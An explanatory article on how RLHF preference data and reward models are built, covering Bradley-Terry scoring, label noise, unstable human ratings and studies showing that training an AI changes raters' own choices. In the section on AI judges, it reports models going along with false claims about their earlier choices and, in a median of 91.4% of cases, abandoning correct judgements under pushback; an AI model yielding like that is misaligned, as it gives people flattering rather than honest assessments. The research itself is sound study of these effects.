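# How preference datasets and reward models change the preferences they record

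## How human ratings become a reward model and a trained assistant

A preference dataset is a collection of judgements about which of two or more responses is better, or how good each one is. Companies that build AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude use these datasets to teach a language model (a program that produces text by predicting what comes next) which answers people prefer. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict the judgements and gives any response a single score. The developer then trains the assistant to produce responses that score highly. Some users rate the assistant's answers, and their ratings can enter the next dataset. OpenAI counted 1.2 billion weekly users of ChatGPT at the end of September 2026, according to ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда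 человек* (2026), a Russian news-agency report. Because some of the people who supply the judgements also use the resulting assistant, the process may record their preferences, change them, or do both.

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which a program learns to collect more reward. For most of its history, a programmer had to write the reward down as a formula. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces an alternative, inferring the goal from comparisons between behaviours, to two groups that proposed it independently in 2011. This approach suits language because most people can pick which of two replies they prefer, even though nobody can write a formula for a helpful one.

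### From a comparison to a score

The process starts with a prompt, such as a request to explain inflation to a teenager. The developer's current model writes two or more responses, and an annotator, usually a paid worker, judges which is better. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes one early project that showed four responses at once, another in which workers scored six or more responses from 1 to 5 and then ranked them, and a third that offered a choice between two. Developers often reduce the result to one chosen and one rejected response. In an early project at Anthropic, the company behind Claude, workers marked the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, but the reward model learned only from which response they preferred (Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, current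 to 2026). "Chosen" in such a record means that the annotator judged the response better than the alternative on the screen, though both may be wrong.

Annotators receive detailed instructions agreed on by the developer and the data vendor, often with long lists of corner cases and priorities. Lambert describes a typical smaller contract as six weeks of weekly deliveries for around $500,000. Lambert and colleagues ask whether professional raters follow the instructions or their own values, but leave the question open. Developers prefer comparisons between outputs of the model they are training, or of its close relatives, because each model has its own writing patterns and learns less from comparisons of another model's text. Annotators therefore choose among responses that one family of models produces at one stage of its development.

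The reward model is usually a copy of a language model with a new final layer that puts out one number in place of a next word. To connect that number to the comparisons, developers rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical assumption from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, the chance that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If 70 of 100 raters prefer A to B, the fitted gap between their scores, r(A) − r(B), is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A 50 to 50 split gives a gap of zero, and a 90 to 10 split gives about 2.2. Only the gap has meaning, so scores of 0.85 and 0 fit the votes exactly as well as 10.85 and 10.

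Training finds the gap by adjusting the scores to reduce a penalty, ln(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen))), summed over all the comparisons. (Lambert and colleagues print this formula with the two scores swapped, which would train the model to favour the rejected answers.) Each vote for A pulls the gap wider, and each vote for B pulls it narrower. At a gap of zero, every vote pulls with a strength of 0.5, so the 70 votes for A outweigh the 30 for B and the gap widens. As it widens, each vote for A pulls less and each vote for B pulls more. At a gap of 0.85, the 70 votes pull with a strength of 0.3 each and the 30 votes with 0.7 each. Both sides then total 21, and the adjustment stops. The model does not need a hundred votes on every pair because one network scores all texts, and what it learns from one comparison carries over to similar ones.

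The formula adds the gaps between scores, so if 70% prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, the model must predict that about 84% prefer A to C. Lambert and colleagues point out that real choices may not follow this pattern. The gap of 0.85 that represents a 70–30 split is also the same whether a hundred raters are each somewhat torn or 70 firmly support A and 30 firmly oppose it. Lambert and colleagues put agreement between reward models and human judgements at roughly 60 to 75% across three projects published between 2020 and 2022. Agreement in this range doesn't necessarily mean that a model learned the ratings poorly, because a model that had learned the 70–30 split perfectly would still disagree with 30 of the 100 raters.

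### From a score to an assistant

Once the reward model exists, the human raters can leave the room. The assistant writes a response, the reward model scores the finished text, and an optimisation algorithm (proximal policy optimisation is a popular one) makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, over a great many prompts. To keep the assistant from drifting into odd text that happens to score well, developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is the model as it stood before preference training. The assistant then maximises

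average score − β × distance from the reference model

where the distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and β sets the price of moving.

Direct preference optimisation reaches the same target without a separate reward model. For any scoring function, the assistant that strikes the best balance in the formula above gives each response its probability under the reference model, multiplied by exp(score/β) and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the score gives β times the logarithm of the ratio of the assistant's probability to the reference model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so that term cancels. The developer can therefore fit the assistant directly to the comparisons, raising the probability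 of chosen responses relative to rejected ones, with the reference model as the baseline. In the example of the hundred raters, ideal training would stop when β times the difference between the two log-ratios reached 0.85.

The developer gives up the ability to inspect the reward model. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, one advantage of the two-stage method is that developers can test the reward model on its own and use it to score responses that no person has judged. But both methods use the same comparisons and the same Bradley-Terry assumption, and any distortion in what the raters recorded is present in both.

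After a model is deployed, its users can also supply ratings. An application may show a user two answers side by side and ask for a choice, or put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. Lambert notes that some developers train on this feedback and others use it only to compare models. Developers also go back to paid raters. He cites Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023 after 14 stages of data collection. After the first round, raters see answers from a model that earlier ratings have already shaped.

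### The assumption of a stable preference

This process treats each comparison as a measurement of the annotator's preference. That is correct only if the annotator already has a preference between A and B before being asked, reports it with no more than random error, and still holds it afterwards. Training also assumes that the comparisons are independent, so that the fortieth judgement of an afternoon counts as much as the first.

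Lambert and colleagues trace the assumption that preferences are stable to the fields RLHF draws on. In control engineering, a reward function returns the same value whenever a system takes the same action in the same state. The energy a motor uses, for example, does not depend on who measures it. Human preferences, however, change with experience. Economics provides some justification for representing them as numbers: the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem shows that if a person's choices meet certain consistency conditions, they can be described as maximising a numerical utility. Real raters may not meet those conditions. Lambert and colleagues also observe that the visual display of options influences choice, and they suspect that judging many examples in sequence shifts a rater's preferences. They report no experiment on the second point, but list it as a question for the field. The alternative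 to a stable preference is a constructed preference, which a person forms while answering.

In the prevailing view, as Lambert and colleagues describe it, RLHF is engineering, and a reward model is good if the assistant it produces is good. This is a fair defence of RLHF as a way to build products, but it doesn't establish what the ratings recorded. If the final test is again whether people approve of the answers, an assistant will pass whether it satisfies preferences people already had or has taught them to like its answers.

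### Four meanings of "preferences changing"

People use the phrase "preferences change" for quite different events. The hundred raters can serve to separate them, with invented numbers.

Response instability, in which raters answer the same question differently at different times, is common. Suppose the raters see the same pair a month later and 70 of the 100 raters again choose A, but 14 people have switched from A to B and 14 from B to A. This can happen even if nobody has changed their mind, and it affects the score even though the total is the same. If 80 raters really favoured A and every rater chose the answer they didn't favour one time in six, the count for A would be 70. The reward model would then learn a gap of 0.85 instead of the true gap of 1.39.

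The interface can also affect raters' judgments. Suppose 76 raters choose A when it appears first and 64 when it appears second. The shift is toward the answer shown first, and it disappears when the layout changes back. Lambert gives the example that users may think a newer "reasoning" model, which works through a problem before replying, is less intelligent if it answers too fast. He adds that the effects of small interface changes on users are not well studied.

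Preference change in the strict sense is a lasting and directional shift in what a person chooses or values. It would occur if the raters spent six months with an assistant that writes in the style of A, and 82 of them then chose A in either layout and still did so long after they stopped using the assistant. To observe this, a researcher has to follow the same people over time.

The spread of views across a population can change independently of all of these. A shift from a 70–30 split to 95–5 is homogenisation, a loss of variety. It might happen because 25 people switched to A, or because the vendor recruited a more uniform set of raters, in which case the recorded preferences narrowed without anyone changing their mind. Variety can shrink in the record, in model outputs or in people's thinking, and a finding about one of these does not apply to the others.

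A reward model trained on 76 votes for A learns the same gap of about 1.15 whether six of those votes came from A's better place on the screen or from six more people coming to prefer it.

### Who supplies the judgements in 2026

Anthropic still engages paid workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", according to its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists preference data for reinforcement learning among both the text and the images in the training corpus. Anthropic gives no quantities, and the summary does not specify whether people or models made the judgements.

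Experts now produce training data alongside crowd workers. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) mentions experienced professionals who created data representing real knowledge work. It does not specify whether they wrote examples, compared answers or both, and it does not mention preference data. Lambert observes that much of the human effort outside preference data now goes into writing prompts and into tasks at the limit of what models can do.

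Users are the third group. Anthropic may train on chats and coding sessions if a user sends feedback, such as by using the thumbs buttons, or otherwise agrees. It may also use data from its employees' work with internal models. OpenAI may train on interactions with ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, subject to users' settings and opt-outs. Neither company states that a thumbs-up becomes a label in a preference dataset. Conversations can enter training in other ways, so these documents show that data from users can be used in training, but not how much of that data consists of approval.

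Much feedback no longer requires a person to make each comparison. A language model can do the judging, and teams new to RLHF often choose this, or a ready-made reward model, to avoid the cost of human data. A program can check some preferences. In mathematics, the chosen response can be the correct one. Lambert also gives the example of a request for a poem about a goldfish in which each sentence must start with the letter g. A poem written to that constraint becomes the chosen response, and one written without it becomes the rejected response. Developers also write some of the targets themselves. Anthropic describes its post-training as aimed at the values in Claude's constitution, which sets out how the assistant should behave.

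How much each of these sources contributes is not public. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) confirms that the company trains its reasoning models through reinforcement learning, but its account of training does not identify whose judgements or which checks supply the reward. Lambert writes that the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. The Anthropic documents show that human comparisons are still used in frontier training, but not how large a share they make up. Human judgement probably matters most on questions where no program can check the answer, such as how warm or long a reply should be, or how far it should contradict the user. An AI judge can replace the human rater on such questions, but it learned from human writing and often from earlier human comparisons, so older ratings still influence the new assistant through it.

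## What a rating records when the preference is formed during the rating

On many questions that no program can check, people have no settled view until someone asks, but the rater still has to choose an answer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should find out whether ratings are preferences at all before asking how best to combine them. Survey researchers and psychologists encountered this problem decades before RLHF existed.

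### Answers from people without an opinion

*The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964) drew on interviews in which the same American voters answered the same policy questions over four years, usually about two years apart. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if they had answered by tossing a coin.

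Converse tested an extreme explanation, that some people hold a fixed opinion and everyone else answers at random. If that were right, only 6 of the 20 would have an opinion, and 7 of the other 14 would repeat their answer by luck. Anyone who changed sides between the first two interviews would be guessing, so their second answer should not help predict their third. This held closely for one question, on the roles of government and private business in housing and electric power, and less well for others. Researchers now use the term non-attitudes for answers from people who have no opinion but reply anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

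Party loyalty was far more stable than any policy opinion, and views on school desegregation were more stable than views on foreign aid. Someone with a firm opinion can give different answers to a vague question, so an unstable answer doesn't prove that a person has no opinion. The figure of 6 in 20 also can't be assumed to hold for people who rate AI answers. As Ghafouri and colleagues accept, choosing between two replies on a screen is often easier than judging a policy in the abstract, and many ratings involve a clear difference in quality. They expect non-attitudes mainly where raters judge political neutrality, harm or controversial advice.

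### Preferences that depend on the form of the question

A person can also care about the options and still have no fixed ranking of them. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked people to choose between two bets and later to price each bet separately. One bet in each pair offered a better chance of winning and the other a bigger prize. As an invented example, the first might offer an 80% chance of $5 and the second a 10% chance of $40, so both are worth $4 on average.

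In three experiments with 261 male undergraduates, Lichtenstein and Slovic found that students who chose the safer of two bets often put a higher price on the riskier one. They varied whether the students named a buying or a selling price and whether they played the bets for real or received an hourly wage. They proposed that someone setting a price starts from the amount to win and adjusts it downward for the poor odds, while choosing has no such natural starting point, so the amount to win affects prices more than choices. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports that they found reversals again among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino.

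Random error alone would not explain why people favour the big prize in one format but not the other. Preference datasets also use both formats, scores and choices. Lichtenstein and Slovic studied bets, not texts, but their result is a reason to check whether the same raters would rank two AI answers one way when scoring them and the opposite way when choosing between them.

In Ghafouri and colleagues' summary of Paul Slovic's 1995 article "The Construction of Preference", people build a preference when asked, from whichever considerations seem relevant, rather than consulting a complete ranking in their heads. Studies of wording fit this account. For example, people choose differently when they read "90% survival rate" than when they read "10% mortality rate", although the two phrases give the same information. A constructed preference is still partly informative. If a rater would choose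 A over B in 75% of contexts, Ghafouri and colleagues accept that it can make sense to train on this as a weak preference for A. They object to training on variation that comes from wording or order, because the assistant should not learn it.

### Raters who do not notice a switched choice

People who form preferences on the spot may not remember well what they chose or why. Petter Johansson and colleagues tested this in 2005 by asking people to choose between two faces, secretly switching the chosen face for the other, and asking for their reasons. Participants caught only 13% of the switches as they happened, and many confidently explained a choice they had not made. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

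Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the trick with AI answers. Fifty people from Prolific, an online platform for paid study participants, each compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset that Anthropic released in 2022. After ten of the choices, a new page showed one answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a written reason. Four of those ten pages showed the answer the participant had rejected.

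Participants pointed out the switch in 18 of 200 cases (9%), and 39 of the 50 people never objected. One participant had preferred an answer that linked Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. The next page showed the rival answer, which called Lucifer itself a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

The written reasons are more informative than the headline rate. In 42 cases the reason fitted the switched answer, as it did for the Lucifer question. In 69 cases it fitted the answer the participant had originally chosen, although the other one was on the screen. Another 71 reasons, such as "Good response. I like it", were too vague to match to either answer. Nine people who had said nothing about any of the four switches described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards, so some participants may have stayed silent out of politeness or doubt.

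Wu treats these results as a warning about the labels that enter RLHF, and argues that it makes no difference whether a silent participant noticed the switch, since the platform would store the same corrupted label. But in ordinary annotation nobody switches the answers, and in this experiment the switch came only after the participant had chosen. A person who misses the switch may still have chosen for good reasons and might choose the same answer tomorrow. In 62% of the 111 unremarked switches with a traceable reason, the reason matched the original choice, which suggests that many of those choices had some basis. The experiment is good evidence that people monitor their choices weakly when they read short, unfamiliar texts in which they have little at stake, but it doesn't measure how many ordinary labels are wrong. Measuring that would require giving people the same pair again, which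 Wu leaves to future work.

The layout probably also made the switch harder to notice. Professional platforms often keep both answers on the screen and don't usually ask for a written reason.

In Wu's one result on ordinary labels, participants agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels on 56.1% of pairs, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Wu connects this to unstable labels, but two groups with stable but different tastes would also produce it. Earlier choice-blindness experiments found that accepting a switched choice can influence later choices, which is a separate question from whether the first choice reflected a real preference.

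### AI judges under the same test

Since language models now do much of the judging, Wu also tried the switch on fifteen of them, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Each model compared 200 pairs and gave its reasons. The experimenter then calmly thanked it for preferring the answer it had not chosen and asked it to elaborate. Nine models went along with the false statement in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six did so in 4.1% to 33.0%.

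These models could reply correctly by doing little more than rereading their own earlier text. When Wu let them give only a choice, without reasons, DeepSeek-R1's rate of accepting false statements rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Only four of the fifteen models became significantly worse, although Wu presents this jump in the abstract as the general finding. One model improved, and six still corrected nearly every false statement.

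Open disagreement had a much larger effect. The experimenter now described the model's choice correctly but said that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider. Of the thirteen models given the correct form of this test, the median model gave in 91.4% of the time.

The 91.4% is relevant when an AI judge sees someone's opinion of the answers before it decides. A judge that labels a dataset normally works through each pair without anyone arguing with it, so the figure is not an error rate for AI labels either. Wu also reports that models accepted false statements more often when their preference was weak. But the study counted a preference as weak if it went against the human label in the dataset, which measures disagreement with people rather than the model's own uncertainty.

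### How many wrong labels a reward model can absorb

Wu tested the effect of wrong labels by training reward models on the 160,800 training pairs of HH-RLHF after swapping "chosen" and "rejected" in a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of them. One reward model had 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and the other had 2 billion. Wu then measured the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers on unaltered test pairs. The smaller model's gap halved when 16.3% of the training labels were wrong, and the larger model's halved at 32.6%.

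Pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the model gives the chosen answer the higher score, fell much more slowly. For the smaller model it dropped by 0.9 percentage points at 10% wrong labels, 2.5 at 20% and 4.5 at 30%. Developers who look only at accuracy could easily miss drops this small. Wu's "virtually unchanged" is too strong for the 4.5-point drop, though. The clean model was only about 17 points more accurate than guessing, so the drop removes about a quarter of its advantage.

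The Bradley-Terry formula explains why the two measures come apart. Take a pair on which 70 of 100 raters prefer A, and flip each vote with probability s. The expected share for A becomes

0.7 × (1 − s) + 0.3 × s = 0.7 − 0.4s

With 10% of votes flipped, A's share is 66% and the fitted gap shrinks from 0.85 to 0.66. With 24% flipped, A's share is about 60% and the gap is half its original size. A still scores higher than B at every flip rate below 50%, so accuracy on this pair doesn't change. For a 90–10 pair, the gap halves at a flip rate of about 19%. Wu's two halving points lie on either side of these values.

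A reward model should therefore learn a smaller gap from noisier votes, and a smaller gap alone does limited harm. If every score difference shrinks by half, the developer can get the same assistant by halving β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Errors that change the order of the answers do more damage. With 10% of labels wrong, the smaller model reversed the order of 11% of test pairs compared with the model trained on clean labels, and with 30% wrong it reversed 20%.

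The damage depended heavily on which pairs had errors. Swapping the 30% of pairs with the narrowest gaps almost eliminated the signal and reversed the order of 40% of test pairs. Swapping the 30% with the widest gaps reversed only 23%. Wu argues that human raters are most likely to make errors when the gap is narrow, which would make real errors more damaging than random ones. That is plausible, but the experiment with the 50 participants did not measure how strongly they preferred the answer they chose.

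Wu also had each reward model pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and used the clean model to grade the picks. With half the labels swapped, which leaves no information in them, the picks were no better than random. The corrupted model, which had learned to rank answers partly by length, still gave its picks higher scores as it chose from more candidates.

Large labelling errors can go unnoticed. Wu gives the example of UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset with a scoring bug. Correcting the scores changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples. People found the bug only by inspecting the data by hand, months after release.

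### Raters who score the same answer twice

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for instability in two existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PRISM, people score chatbot answers on a 100-point scale, and in PluriHarms, 100 people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. They searched for pairs of very similar items rated by the same person and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms. The median inconsistency rate per rater was 56.4% in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms.

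The PRISM figures probably overstate the instability. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical responses. Scoring two different answers differently isn't necessarily inconsistent, and PRISM participants were often supposed to do so when they rated several models' answers to one message. The median of 56.4% may have the same problem, since a wider search that matched pairs by prompt similarity found almost the same rate, about 55%.

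Ghafouri and colleagues then narrowed the 136 pairs to 44 with the same prompt, response and model. The scores in these pairs differed by 35 points on average and by as much as 90. The researchers sorted the pairs into four types.

| Type | What the rating reflects | Example, with one person's scores | Cases | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the rater answers because the task demands it | A polite reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude or give less weight |
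| Constructed preference | A judgement built from whatever stands out at the time | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 | Improve the question; interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | Confusion or careless reading | A reply that only repeats the prompt: 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference, not yet settled | A real but still unsteady view | A reply that agrees with a political statement: 63 and 85 | 1 | Use for training |

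The 44 cases show that some people give very different scores to the same text. They can't be used to estimate how common this is, because the selection left out everyone who repeated an item and gave a similar score. Sorting the cases into types also depended on the researchers' interpretation. They classified a case as a non-attitude partly because they could think of no plausible preference about a greeting, which helps explain why all 18 cases with greetings, thanks and similar content ended up in that group.

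Carelessness is a simpler explanation for much of this. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks and are consistent on clear-cut items, and that the inconsistencies vary with wording and content. Their persistence is some evidence against carelessness, but their variation is weaker evidence, because people may well pay less attention to a greeting than to a question about slavery.

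PluriHarms included three pairs of prompts that a single researcher judged to make the same request in different words. Across these pairs, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. In a pair about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the differences largely cancelled out, leaving averages of 48 and 49. A pair about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems had a similar rate, 24%, but the averages were 80 and 65. The wording shifted the reactor ratings in one direction overall, so collecting more raters would not remove the difference. However, some raters may have seen a real difference between the two reactor requests.

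Asking raters the same question again may not reveal that they interpret it differently. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, each may answer consistently while judging a different quality.

### What a consistency filter removes

If inconsistent ratings carry little information, a developer might drop the people who give them. Ghafouri and colleagues tried this on PluriHarms. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, measured how much each person's scores varied within a theme, and divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's scores. A person with a ratio well below 1 counts as consistent, while a ratio near 1 means the person's scores vary as much within a theme as across the dataset.

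The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average than the other half. According to the paper, filtering out the inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but this figure seems to combine two comparisons. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters and counted a prompt as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with draws from all raters, the verdict changed for 17 of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms (about 11%) when they drew only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. Together, the two counts come to almost 19% of the prompts.

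Some raters also look consistent on this ratio because they score near the top of the scale. A rater who gives 100 to every prompt about self-harm and 0 to harmless prompts elsewhere has a ratio of 0 and looks perfectly consistent, because the scores within the theme don't vary. A second rater grades the prompts in each theme by severity and gives 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. This person's ratio is about 1, which the researchers read as a sign of weak or absent preferences, although the rater may give the same scores a month later. Dividing by each person's usual variation does prevent the crudest version of this problem, because someone who scores nearly everything in the dataset between 95 and 100 also has a ratio near 1. But the measure doesn't include repeated ratings of the same prompt, so fine distinctions can look like instability.

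The filter may also remove a point of view. The raters it drops are more permissive on average, and some of them may sincerely believe that an answer about software security does little harm. Removing them makes the dataset stricter, even though nobody decided that it should be. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the permissiveness as a bias that comes with inconsistency. They found that demographic, political and psychological traits barely predicted who was inconsistent, so the filter does not single out an obvious social group, but people can share a view about harm without sharing any of those traits.

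A third possibility, which would support using the filter, is that inconsistent raters may be answering at random. Random answers on a scale from 0 to 100 average about 50, so if attentive raters put most prompts above that, random answers will look permissive even though they express no view. The correlation between inconsistency and lower harm scores (−0.65) fits all of these explanations, and repeated ratings of the same prompts would help distinguish them. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces a better reward model.

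The paper also answers the objection that a richer statistical model could account for the noise, for instance by estimating each rater's reliability and each item's difficulty. It acknowledges that such models exist, but argues that the four types call for different remedies and that a standard noise model has difficulty handling errors that lean toward permissiveness. However, a model with a separate parameter for each rater could correct for someone who is consistently permissive. With only one rating per item, it would have difficulty distinguishing a person with no opinion from one with an unusual opinion. Repeating about 5% of the items would help, and the paper estimates that this would add $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget.

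### Changing the choices while the goal stays the same

In the studies discussed so far, researchers had to guess what the raters wanted. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, avoided this by giving participants a goal. They taught people a simple game in which a delivery vehicle loses one point per move and gains one point per coin and 50 points at its destination. Participants then chose between short clips of two routes.

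Even when the points are fixed, people can judge a clip in different ways. Suppose one clip shows three moves away from the destination and a coin being collected, for a total of −2, and another shows three moves toward the destination, for a total of −3. A person who adds up the points within each clip prefers the first, while a person who judges how good the decisions were prefers the second, because its route will reach the 50 points sooner. The paper calls the first standard partial return and the second regret. Most RLHF algorithms for tasks with many steps assume that people use partial return.

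The researchers could push people toward either standard. In an experiment with about 40 people per group, the screen displayed each route's partial return or its regret, and choices moved toward the number shown, though nobody told participants to use it. Teaching people to calculate one of the two numbers also worked, with ten people per group. When the trained participants moved on to a different game, only those who had learned partial return still followed their standard measurably more than an untrained group did. The researchers suspect that calculating regret had tired the others, and they note that untrained people already leaned toward regret.

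Changing only the question had smaller effects. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" rather than "Which path do you prefer?" moved choices significantly toward partial return. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" did not shift choices significantly toward regret. In a version of the game with an element of chance, a question designed to promote a third standard, based on expected results, moved people significantly toward regret instead. These groups had only nine or ten people each, so the failures to find an effect are weak evidence of no effect.

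Participants knew the same point values whichever version they saw, so their choices differed because of how they turned those values into an answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend such interventions because an algorithm learns better from people who choose in the way it assumes. In most of their experiments, the reward function learned from the influenced choices led to better play. One exception was the group trained to use partial return, whose choices matched the assumed standard more closely but led to worse play.

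The difference between partial return and regret matters less for chatbots, because most RLHF for language models treats a whole reply as a single step, where the two largely coincide. But developers' instructions to annotators can influence choices in a similar way. In the game, the researchers could compare the learned reward with the true point values, but chatbot developers have no such values. If new instructions make the ratings more orderly, developers cannot tell from the ratings alone whether the ratings have moved closer to what people want or only closer to what the formula assumes.

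## How rating and training an AI changes the people who do it

Rating AI answers may change the raters themselves, which is different from recording their preferences inaccurately. Annotators may be influenced by knowing that their choices will train an AI, by making the same kind of judgement repeatedly, by committing to one answer each time, and by learning to apply someone else's guidelines. Researchers have studied all of these influences, though mostly with bargaining games, patient profiles, faces and survey questions rather than AI answers.

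### Knowing that the choices will train an AI

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. A player who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often refuse offers below 30% of the total.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, had 213 people accept or refuse 24 offers of $1 to $6. They told 110 of them, picked at random, that an AI would learn from their decisions and that they would meet it in a later session. A webcam icon and the words "Offer used to train AI" reminded them of this in every round. The other 103 were told nothing about training. The people who thought they were training an AI refused more offers of $1 to $3, a difference of roughly a third of a standard deviation, inferred from the paper's test statistics.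 The two groups responded similarly to offers of $4 to $6.

The trainers might have refused unfair offers for their own gain, since an AI that learned to make fair offers would pay them more next time. In a second experiment, Treiman and colleagues removed this incentive for 107 people by telling them that only others would face the AI. These people still refused unfair offers more often than a control group of 101, by roughly two-thirds of a standard deviation, and about as often as 127 people who expected to face the AI themselves. TRIADS, the university institute that funded the work, describes a similar result from a version in which nobody in the study would face the trained AI.

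Refusing unfair offers cost participants little in these experiments. They received 5% of what they won in one randomly drawn round, so refusing a $3 offer cost 15 cents if that round was drawn, and less than a cent on average. *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024), an article from the researchers' university, WashU, puts the cost at "a few bucks", which is far too high for this payment scheme. Treiman and colleagues suggest that people might put their own earnings first if more money were at stake.

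Evidence for a lasting effect came a year later in Treiman, Ho and Kool's *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024), which reports five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 people according to WashU. As before, people who believed they were training an AI held out for fairer offers. The researchers then invited participants back and told them that their answers would no longer train anything. Those who had trained an AI the first time continued to hold out for fairer offers. The first session lasted about five minutes and the second took place two or three days later, according to GovTech's newspaper story *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us* (2024). The trainers still gave up money for fairness when the researchers removed the webcam icon from the screen to make people feel less watched.

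Treiman and colleagues conclude that the behaviour had become a habit. Among studies of people who train AI, theirs comes closest to showing a preference change in the strict sense, because the shift had a direction and persisted after the reason for it was gone. But the researchers observed it over days, in the game where people had picked it up. Someone who refused $3 on Monday may refuse it again on Wednesday to be consistent, without caring more about fairness. A shift in other decisions, such as those in a different bargaining game, would be better evidence that people had come to care more about fairness.

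It is also unclear whether the participants were trying to teach the AI anything. The researchers had not asked about motives, and Kool told WashU that the setting may have brought out a natural tendency to refuse unfair offers. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) examined this by changing the AI's role. The researchers told some participants that they were training an AI that would respond to their own proposals in a later session. Accepting low offers would then earn them money immediately and again later, when the AI accepted low offers from them. Participants refused unfair offers anyway, and Treiman and colleagues conclude that they relied more on intuition than on deliberation. That conclusion assumes that a person who deliberates will aim for the most money, but someone who has thought carefully may still not want an AI that accepts bad deals.

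The effect seems to depend on attention too. In *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) studied the kind of consent notice that privacy rules increasingly require. In one experiment, they varied whether people could opt into AI training and whether they could read about how their data would train an AI for future participants. Most people opted in, but most did not read the information. Those who opted in without reading it behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read it refused more unfair offers. Because these readers chose to read it, they may already have differed from the others. In a second experiment, a brief notice and a detailed one produced similar reading times and similar changes in behaviour.

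If this carries over to chatbots, most people who use an assistant without reading its consent setting would behave as they otherwise would. Paid annotators differ because they know their job is to train an AI, and they have to read the instructions. This doesn't necessarily make their ratings flawed, since a developer may want to know how people think an assistant should behave rather than how they would behave themselves. It becomes a problem when the two differ in a way the developer has overlooked. Treiman gave GovTech the example of people who drive extra carefully because a self-driving car is learning from them. In a city where drivers often run short yellow lights, a car that learned to drive perfectly might be more dangerous.

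### Two weeks of judging patients

Annotators also get a lot of practice. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, in up to five sessions over as much as two weeks. Eight facts described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session contained 60 pairs. The same six pairs appeared twice in every session, and the researchers shuffled the order of the facts and the patients' positions on the screen so that people would not recognise the repeats. The results describe only the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, out of 1,227 who passed the attention checks.

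The researchers' first measure, response stability, concerns the repeated pairs:

response stability = times the person gave their more frequent answer / times they saw the pair

A person who saw a pair ten times and chose patient A eight times has a stability of 0.8, or an instability of 20%. Average instability ranged from 6% to 20%. It was lowest when seven facts favoured one patient and a single fact favoured the other, and higher when the facts were evenly divided.

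These percentages are easy to underestimate. A random pair of the ten answers from the person who answered eight to two will differ 36% of the time. Someone who decided by tossing a coin would score an instability of about 38% over ten showings, rather than 50%, because one side usually comes up more than five times.

Keswani and colleagues argue that the instability is not just random noise, because it was higher when a person found the pair difficult, used more of the facts or took longer to decide. The link with difficulty is weak evidence, because under the Bradley-Terry model purely random error also changes the answer most often when the two scores are close.

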